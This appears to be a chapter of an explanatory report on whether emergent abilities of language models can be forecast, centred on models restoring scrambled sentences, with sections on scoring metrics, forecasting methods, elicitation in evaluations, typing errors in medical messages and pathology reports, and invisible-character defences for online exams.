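Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the suddenness often comes from the way researchers score the answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple version of the mechanism. Suppose a model's underlying skill $z$ grows gradually with its scale $s$, and the benchmark counts a success only when the skill exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

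$$z_s = a\log s + b \qquad\qquad A_s = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } z_s > \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The score $A_s$ jumps from 0 to 1 at one particular size, although nothing sudden happens to the skill.

Scoring whole sentences has a similar effect. If a model restores each word with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it restores a full 20-word sentence with probability $p^{20}$.

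| Chance of restoring each word | Average number of words right | Chance that the whole sentence is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

Between the first row and the last, the model goes from 16 correct words to almost 20. If we count only perfect sentences, it goes from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding. In practice errors probably cluster, because a model that misreads the subject of a sentence is likely to misread related words too. Perfect sentences would then be more common than the table shows for the same average number of correct words, but they would still become common much later than correct words.

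*Quanta Magazine* describes how Schaeffer and his colleagues applied this idea to addition. When they measured how much of the digit sequence was correct, larger models did steadily better and the sudden jump disappeared.

Wei, Tay and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete. They agreed that requiring an exact match can hide gradual progress, but they had also found sudden rises on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require a long answer. For six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the penalty that pretraining reduces was falling even in small models whose scores were close to chance, so progress had begun before the scores rose. But they couldn't use the penalty to predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

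Later studies found jumps that remain under continuous scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) looked at two large multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. It replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave to the right answer, and also with the Brier score, which for a single question is:

$$\text{Brier} = (1-q)^2 + \sum_{k} r_k^2$$

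Here $q$ is the probability the model gave to the right choice, and the $r_k$ are the probabilities it gave to the wrong ones. The score for a whole exam is the average over its questions. A model that gives each of four choices 25 percent scores 0.75, and one that always gives the right choice 100 percent scores 0. By all three measures, performance began to improve only once the model's average pretraining penalty fell below a certain level.

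*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained to add numbers that differed only in the random choices made during training. The researchers tested them on longer sums and scored each model on a continuous measure, its largest penalty on any single token. The scores still fell into two clusters. If large language models behave like this, even a perfect forecast could give only the probability that a model of a certain size will have a skill. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. These findings are only indirectly relevant to scrambled text, but they show that using a continuous measure doesn't always remove the jump.

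### Does the jump disappear for scrambled sentences?

Scrambled Bench can directly test whether the gap between GPT-4 and the other models comes only from scoring that requires perfect sentences, because its recovery rate gives partial credit. A model that restores a share $p$ of the scrambled words and copies the rest unchanged will have a recovery rate of roughly $p$. So if the scoring is the only cause, most of the gap should disappear when the models are compared by recovery rate.

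On fully scrambled sentences without examples, GPT-4 recovered 96 percent, while every open model scored below zero. Cao and colleagues' tables don't give the negative values, but you can calculate them from the edit distances. The next table gives recovery rates in percent, calculated this way, for the runs with three solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | RS, 20% | KFL | RS, 50% | KF | RS, 100% |
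|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 23 | 10 | −18 | −30 | −44 |
| Llama-2-13b | 48 | 44 | 13 | 1 | −43 |
| Llama-2-70b | 71 | 75 | 45 | 46 | −26 |
| Falcon-40b | 36 | 13 | −3 | −14 | −38 |
| Falcon-180b | 85 | 88 | 68 | 72 | 13 |
| GPT-4 | 95 | 97 | 96 | 96 | 96 |

Within each open family, the larger model does better in every column. On the milder scrambles the improvement is large and fairly regular, and every model that can handle half-scrambled text can also handle the easier kinds. Someone who saw these results could reasonably have expected improvement in the last column to follow.

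The last column alone gives almost no basis for forecasting GPT-4's score. Llama-2's score barely changes between 7 and 13 billion parameters and is still well below zero at 70 billion. If scores are plotted against the logarithm of model size, a straight line through the last two models reaches GPT-4's score at about 14,000 trillion parameters, which is absurdly large. A straight line is the wrong shape because scores can climb quickly once a model begins to get words right, as in the KF column, where Llama-2 goes from −30 to 46.

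Negative scores are also a poor measure of how close a model is to succeeding, because a model that copies the scrambled text scores higher than one that tries to restore it and fails badly. Without examples, Flan-T5-xxl scored −1 percent and Falcon-180b −18 percent. Yet Falcon-180b gained more than Flan-T5-xxl from fully scrambled passages when answering questions about them. Much of the variation in scores below zero may therefore reflect how models fail rather than how well they read.

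The question task avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to write out the passage. Scores on this task rise in smaller steps. Fully scrambled evidence gave Llama-2-7b no benefit, but it gave Llama-2-13b 12 percent of the gain from clean evidence, Llama-2-70b 34 percent, and the three OpenAI models between 58 and 88 percent. The lower figures are uncertain, since Llama-2-13b's 12 percent comes from just nine questions. Still, GPT-4 looks much less exceptional on this task than on the recovery task.

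So the metric objection explains part of the jump. Open models could get some information from scrambled text well before they could restore it, which the recovery rate didn't show because it fell below zero. But GPT-4's lead over Falcon-180b is too large to come from the scoring. With three examples, GPT-4's output was still about 5 edits per passage away from the original text, while Falcon-180b's was 117 edits away.

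Part of that lead may arise because each word a model restores becomes context for the others. The more words a model recognises, the more help it has with the rest, so a small improvement in reading single words could produce a large improvement in reading sentences, even on a measure that gives partial credit. Nobody seems to have tested this, but an easy test would be to give the same models scrambled words alone and in sentences.

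*From Approximation to Emergence* argues that a claim of emergence is stronger if it also holds across different prompts and different parts of the test, and is supported by evidence of a mechanism. Prompting affects scores here but doesn't change the overall pattern. Including three examples in the prompt raised Falcon-180b's score only from −18 to 13 percent. Cao and colleagues don't give separate recovery rates for names, rare words and common words, and nobody outside OpenAI can look for the mechanism in GPT-4.

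### Plotting the scores against size

Cao and colleagues suggest that the ability might appear as models grow, and plotted performance on fully scrambled text against the number of parameters. Scores rose with size on the news questions but improved little on the DREAM dialogues, even at 180 billion parameters.

OpenAI has not disclosed the parameter counts of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, the two best models on the recovery task, so the plot can't show whether size explains GPT-4's performance. GPT-4's score might roughly fit the trend if it were ten times as large as Falcon-180b, but if the two were about the same size, something else would have to explain almost all of the difference between their scores.

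A comparison of two models of similar size suggests that factors other than size matter a lot. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (2022) gives text-davinci-003's size as 175 billion parameters, almost the same as Falcon-180b's. But text-davinci-003 beat Falcon-180b on fully scrambled sentences by 37 points without examples and by 24 points with them. Falcon-180b was run in compressed form, which may have lowered its scores, but the two models also differed in their training text and post-training.

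Text-davinci-003 has as many parameters as the original GPT-3, which recovered only 2 percent of KFL words without examples in 2020. Text-davinci-003 had a recovery rate of 82 percent on KFL sentences. The tests are very different, because sentences provide context and contain many short words that KFL can't change. But a forecast based on parameter counts alone would have shown no progress between the two models.

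A better plot would use training compute, which reflects both the amount of training text and the number of parameters. Wei, Tay and colleagues give the example of two DeepMind models, Chinchilla and Gopher, which used similar compute although Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters. But compute doesn't capture post-training or how much garbled text was in the data, and OpenAI has published neither for GPT-4.

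### Methods for forecasting a particular skill

Pretraining loss follows compute so closely that developers can predict it accurately before they train a large model. Predicting a particular skill is harder, and researchers have tried two main approaches.

Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 public models instead of training new ones. Families of models differ in how much they gain from the same amount of compute, which makes it hard to put them all on one curve. Ruan's solution is to describe each model by its position on a few general scales of capability, and to assume that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. In a simplified version with one scale, a model from family $f$ trained with compute $C$ has capability $S$, and its accuracy on a task follows an S-shaped curve:

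$$S = \theta_f \log C + \nu_f \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta S)}}$$

Each model family has its own $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$, and each task has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. An S-shaped curve is nearly flat, then steep, then flat again, so it can look like a jump even though one formula describes all of it. If small models already score slightly above chance, their scores can indicate where the steep part will begin. Ruan reports that several supposedly emergent abilities follow such curves and can be predicted from small models. Ruan also reports that GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, where a model takes a series of actions, could be predicted from simpler benchmarks.

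The method should suit scrambled text reasonably well. Single-word unscrambling is an obvious task to try, since it was one of the best-known examples of emergence. For whole sentences, a forecaster would have to replace the recovery rate with a score that can't go below zero, such as the share of words restored. GPT-4's unknown compute would be less of an obstacle than in Cao and colleagues' plot, because the model's results on other benchmarks could place it on the capability scales. But those results require a finished model, so this would predict an untested skill in a model that already exists. To predict a future model's skill, the forecaster would still need to know its compute and guess how efficient its family will be.

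In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied models that were still at chance on a task. They found that fine-tuning on the task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data, then fitted a curve to estimate when the ability would appear without fine-tuning. They tested this on four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA), none of which involves garbled text. In some cases they accurately predicted whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

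Being able to forecast across a fourfold increase in compute is useful, but the range is short. The largest PaLM used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, and a forecast for GPT-4 might have had to cover an even larger increase.

Cao and colleagues did something like the first step of this method when they fine-tuned Llama-2-13b on scrambled articles, which gave a fairly small model some of the skill. To make a forecast, they would have needed several model sizes and several amounts of data. They also did this after GPT-4 had come out, but OpenAI had smaller models years earlier and could have run the experiment on them if anyone there had been interested in scrambled sentences.

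*Beyond Confidence* tries to predict a model's performance from the model's assessment of itself, and one of its tests is BIG-bench's unscrambling task. Like Ruan's use of benchmark results, this method works only once the model exists.

### What a forecaster could have known in early 2023

Work published by the end of 2022 showed that larger models were better at unscrambling words, that solved examples helped a great deal, and that the largest models did clearly better than chance on full anagrams. A reader could safely have predicted that GPT-4 would restore scrambled words better than GPT-3. They could also reasonably have expected models to master KFL before random scrambles, since models in 2020 recovered more words when more letters stayed in place.

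Predicting when a model would restore whole sentences reliably was much harder. Even a forecast as precise as 95 percent of words right, give or take two points, would have left the chance of a perfect 20-word sentence anywhere between 23 and 54 percent. Forecasters also had no good way to arrive at the 95 percent, because the public scores were for words on their own. GPT-3's 15 percent on KFL words would have made whole sentences look hopeless, since it left out how much the words of a sentence help to identify each other.

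Reversed words would have misled a forecaster even more. In 2020 every GPT-3 model scored about zero on them, so there was no trend to extend. Four years later, GPT-4o scored 95 percent when Yu and colleagues asked it to restore maths problems with every word reversed.

A forecast also requires someone to choose which skill to predict. OpenAI tested models on single scrambled words in 2020, the contributors to BIG-bench also chose that task, and *Inducing Character-level Structure* tested text-davinci-003 on it in 2022. But Cao and colleagues knew of no earlier study of how language models handle text scrambled as heavily as theirs. GPT-4 had been on sale for more than eight months when they posted their paper.

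## Scrambled and misspelled input in deployed systems

Cao and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 dated 14 March 2023 and posted their paper on 30 November. For the eight and a half months in between, people could use a model that restored fully scrambled sentences, but nobody had published a measurement of how well it did so. They made the measurement somewhat before they posted the paper, but they can't have had the full results before 4 August, the date of the last news items in the test, which was almost five months after the model's date.

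The test needed only 418 short news passages, a few lines of code to shuffle the letters, and access to the model. Some users may well have noticed the ability by pasting in jumbled text, but these scattered observations don't reach the people who need to know what a model can do, such as a developer writing its documentation or a hospital deciding whether to buy it.

### What a fixed list of tests leaves out

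A fixed list of tests covers only the skills that someone thought to include. Testers often know about some of the gaps. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, listed several risks that its own protocol would not catch, including advice that helps someone create an engineered pandemic, and recommended separate tests for them. But its staff could list only the risks they had already thought of. A list of known gaps written in early 2023 would probably not have included the ability to read scrambled sentences.

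*perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents an IBM tool that alters text in 68 ways, from typing errors to extra line breaks, so that researchers can check whether a model's answers stay the same. None of the alterations that Tran recommends for robustness tests shuffles all the letters of a word. This is sensible because the tool concentrates on changes that a real user might make. However, a tester who used only the recommended alterations would miss the ability Cao and colleagues found, which is reading words whose letters are fully scrambled.

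### Failed tests and elicitation

A tester can also look for the right skill and still miss it if the prompt doesn't bring it out. A tester who used only the plain prompt would have badly underestimated text-davinci-003 on lightly scrambled text and Llama-3.1-70B on text with invisible characters.

Government testing institutes now treat this as a standard problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers elicitation, which means improving a finished model's performance through methods such as careful prompts and external tools, and warns that poor elicitation leads testers to underestimate models. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of such institutes, recommends as best practice that testers run elicitation experiments while designing and carrying out automated evaluations, in which a program grades the answers.

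The US standards agency NIST has drafted similar guidance, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's three stages: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance should make reports easier to compare, but it starts from a chosen objective, so it offers little help in finding a skill that nobody has asked about.

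How much elicitation a tester needs depends on what the result is for. If the worry is that someone will misuse a model, the best score matters, because a determined person can try many prompts and testing only a plain prompt could miss a dangerous skill. A hospital needs to know how the model performs with the prompt it will use and with messages as patients write them. The best score alone would make the model look more reliable than it is in ordinary use.

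### Correcting typing errors in pathology reports

Repairing damaged text can be useful in itself. *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* (2026) tests open models on correcting typing errors in 31 Japanese pathology reports, each 100 to 400 characters long. The researchers divided the text into words and inserted errors with a probability of 0.1, which probably means about one word in ten. They deleted, inserted and swapped characters, and imitated a typical Japanese typing error in which the software that turns phonetic input into characters picks the wrong ones. That last error can produce a real word, so checking against a dictionary may not catch it.

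A pathologist then counted the correct repairs, the missed errors and the changes that a model should not have made. Replacing an error with another error counted as both a missed error and a false change. The pathologist separately counted cases in which a model dropped or distorted a whole phrase or sentence.

These counts suit a hospital better than Cao and colleagues' recovery rate, because a model could leave out a short sentence such as "no tumour cells" and still score highly on recovery. Zhu and colleagues found that a model rewrote passages it was only meant to correct, so the risk is real. But the sample of 31 reports, with at most 12,400 characters in total, is too small to show how often a model would make a rare but dangerous change, and the errors were artificial.

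### Patients' messages with typing errors

In other uses, the model has to act on a flawed message without being asked to correct it. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested how such flaws affect medical advice. The study used 61 invented cancer cases, each with a patient's question, and 147 health questions from Reddit. Four models answered them: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a model built for medicine.

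The researchers altered each message in nine ways. To simulate typing errors, they inserted or replaced letters at 3 percent of positions. In their example, this damages four of thirty words, including one that becomes "somekthing". To create odd spacing, they inserted one to three spaces or line breaks at 1.5 percent of positions. They also changed the patient's gender, the tone, the punctuation and the capitalization.

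The smaller Llama model then reduced each answer to three yes-or-no recommendations: whether the patient should manage at home, visit a clinician, or receive a test or other resource. Models can give different answers to the same message, so the researchers ran the unaltered messages repeatedly and subtracted that normal variation. The table shows the remaining effect on the advice about managing at home, in percentage points.

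| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to less care | Wrongly changed to less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Odd spacing | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

The last column covers only the messages for which the researchers had reliable judgements from clinicians, so it can exceed the one before it.

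Typing errors clearly made the advice less stable, but may not have made it less cautious. The 1.0-point shift towards less care is too small to distinguish from chance, so most of the additional changes seem to have been towards more care. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage for all nine alterations, but for typing errors the 7 points include changes in either direction. Typing errors still did some harm, because wrong advice to stay at home rose by 1.8 points, which the researchers count as significant.

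Odd spacing shifted the models more clearly towards less care, but this part of the test may have changed more than the spacing. In the web version of the paper, the example of odd spacing also has the word "male" inserted twice into a message from a woman. This could be a typesetting fault, or the models could have received the message in that form.

Gourabathina and colleagues found no change in overall accuracy on these messages, which shows how an average can hide errors that matter to patients. In a second experiment, the models diagnosed 1,333 cases based mostly on medical exam questions. Here typing errors did lower accuracy, by 7.0 points when the model received the whole case at once and by 6.5 points when it gathered the facts over several questions. These two figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that conversation makes the problem worse.

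Oddly, every alteration in the second experiment lowered accuracy by about 5 to 9 points, whether it scrambled the spacing, swapped the patient's gender or merely turned full stops into exclamation marks. Models may be this sensitive to any change, but some difference between the original run and all the later ones could also produce such a uniform drop. Repeating the unaltered cases would help to rule that out.

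MIT News also reported that the same changes don't affect the accuracy of human clinicians. The published follow-up, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), supports a narrower claim. The researchers asked 36 medical students to make the same three recommendations for 800 case descriptions. Changes of gender and tone shifted the models' choices more than the students', while the students reacted more strongly to summaries written by a model. None of the descriptions had added typing errors or odd spacing, so the study doesn't show how well people cope with those, though a doctor would probably read "somekthing" without trouble.

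### Why restoring the text doesn't guarantee the same answer

It may seem contradictory that GPT-4 can restore a sentence with every letter out of place while a few typing errors can change a model's medical advice. Part of the explanation is that the two tasks leave different margins for error. Suppose a typing error lowers the log-odds of the right choice by 0.3, where the log-odds of a probability $p$ are:

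$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An error too small to make a model restore any word incorrectly can still change a close decision. As a made-up example, suppose a model restoring a word gives the right one a probability of 99.3 percent. The error lowers this to 99.1 percent, and the model still writes the right word. If the model is instead choosing between two treatments and gives the better one 52.5 percent, the same shift lowers this to 45 percent, and the model now favors the other treatment.

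Tran gives twelve examples of such changes from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Each edit altered the question but not the four possible answers. When the question read "Which off the following is NOT a form of precipitation?", a model switched its answer from wind to snow. When "Which is a chemical change?" began with "hWahc", a model switched from frying an egg to crushing a piece of bread. Three of the twelve changes came from doubled spaces alone.

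The test counted the choice with the highest probability, after adjusting for length, as the model's answer, instead of having the model write one. This involves no random sampling, so chance variation between runs can't easily explain the changes, though it could in the medical study. But when two choices are almost tied, even a small shift in their probabilities can change the answer. Tran picked the twelve examples to illustrate the problem, and in all of them a right answer becomes wrong, so they don't show how common such changes are.

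Average accuracy can understate how much an edit changes a model's answers. Replacing words with similar ones, such as "of" with "off", lowered average accuracy by only 0.85 percentage points on 1,172 questions, or about ten questions, but around fifty answers changed in each model. If every change was between right and wrong, about thirty right answers became wrong and twenty wrong ones became right.

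An answer may change because the decision was close, but a model may also react to the way someone writes, even when it recognises every word. In its training text, careful and hurried messages probably got different replies, so the style of a message is a clue to what comes next. The results for lower-case text fit this idea. Removing capitals doesn't misspell any words, but it moved the advice towards less care more than typing errors did.

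Asking the model to write out a clean copy first could help with misread words, as it did for Qwen3-30B with invisible characters. It would do less about the effect of style, because the model would still see the original message when it gave its advice. A hospital could use one request to produce the clean copy and a second to answer from that copy alone, but then any mistake in the copy would reach the advice, because the model couldn't check it against the original.

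### Invisible characters on exam websites

Sometimes the goal is instead to make a model fail. In the first version of their study, Zhuo and colleagues proposed a way to stop candidates in online exams from using language models. Detectors of model-written answers are unreliable and rarely provide convincing evidence, so they suggested altering the questions in advance by adding invisible characters after every visible one. A candidate would see a normal question, but anyone who copied it into a chatbot would also copy the invisible characters.

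The method works very well against some models, such as Qwen3-30B, but DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved most of the maths problems under the heaviest noise. A candidate would choose a model that still works, so the method protects only as well as it works against the best model available.

With the same number of insertions, Qwen3-30B did considerably better on a Chinese translation of the maths problems than on the English originals. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that this is because a Chinese character carries more information than an English letter. The protection might therefore be weaker on Luogu, a Chinese programming contest site and one of the places they intended it for.

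An exam site that adopted the method would also have to keep testing it, because a new model could defeat it without warning. As with GPT-4, there could be a delay between a model's release and the measurement of its ability, but here the site would be relying on the model's inability. More simply, a candidate could photograph the screen, since the photograph would contain no invisible characters. The characters might also inconvenience honest candidates, such as those who use screen readers. The abstract of the later version, *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, no longer mentions exams and instead focuses on how much performance the models keep.

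Filters that look for readable words face the same difficulty, because a model may understand text that the filter doesn't recognise.

### What a test report should state

Readers can interpret a score on damaged text only if they know how the tester obtained it. Cao and colleagues' test of GPT-4 on fully scrambled news passages provides most of what a reader needs:

| Information | GPT-4 on the news questions |
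|---|---|
| Type and rate of damage | All letters shuffled in every word, numerals unchanged |
| Prompt | No solved examples, ending in "the answer is" |
| Model version | gpt-4-0314 |
| Accuracy on clean text | 97.7% |
| Accuracy on damaged text | 93.4% |
| Accuracy on unreadable text | 62.1% |

The type of damage needs an exact description because, as Tran points out, "typos" may mean different edits in different studies. Zhu and colleagues made one error in each affected word, the ICML version of the invisible-character study made four, and the medical study altered 3 percent of all positions. The description should also state whether the damage can alter numerals.

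Testers should report the full prompt, along with any other prompts they tried and the scores those prompts got. The exact model version is just as important, because companies can replace the model behind a familiar name, as Make did with gpt-4-0314.

Readers need both baselines to tell how much the damage lowered accuracy and how much of the score required no reading. Testers should also say how uncertain these figures are. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that the usual ways of reporting benchmark results can rest on unstated assumptions and misjudge uncertainty. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, notes that developers, government agencies and independent researchers have different disclosure practices, and proposes common principles to make their results easier to compare. For damaged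 text, a second run on the clean version would show how often answers change when the input stays the same. Testers could then subtract those changes and report how many answers the damage turned from right to wrong, and how many from wrong to right.
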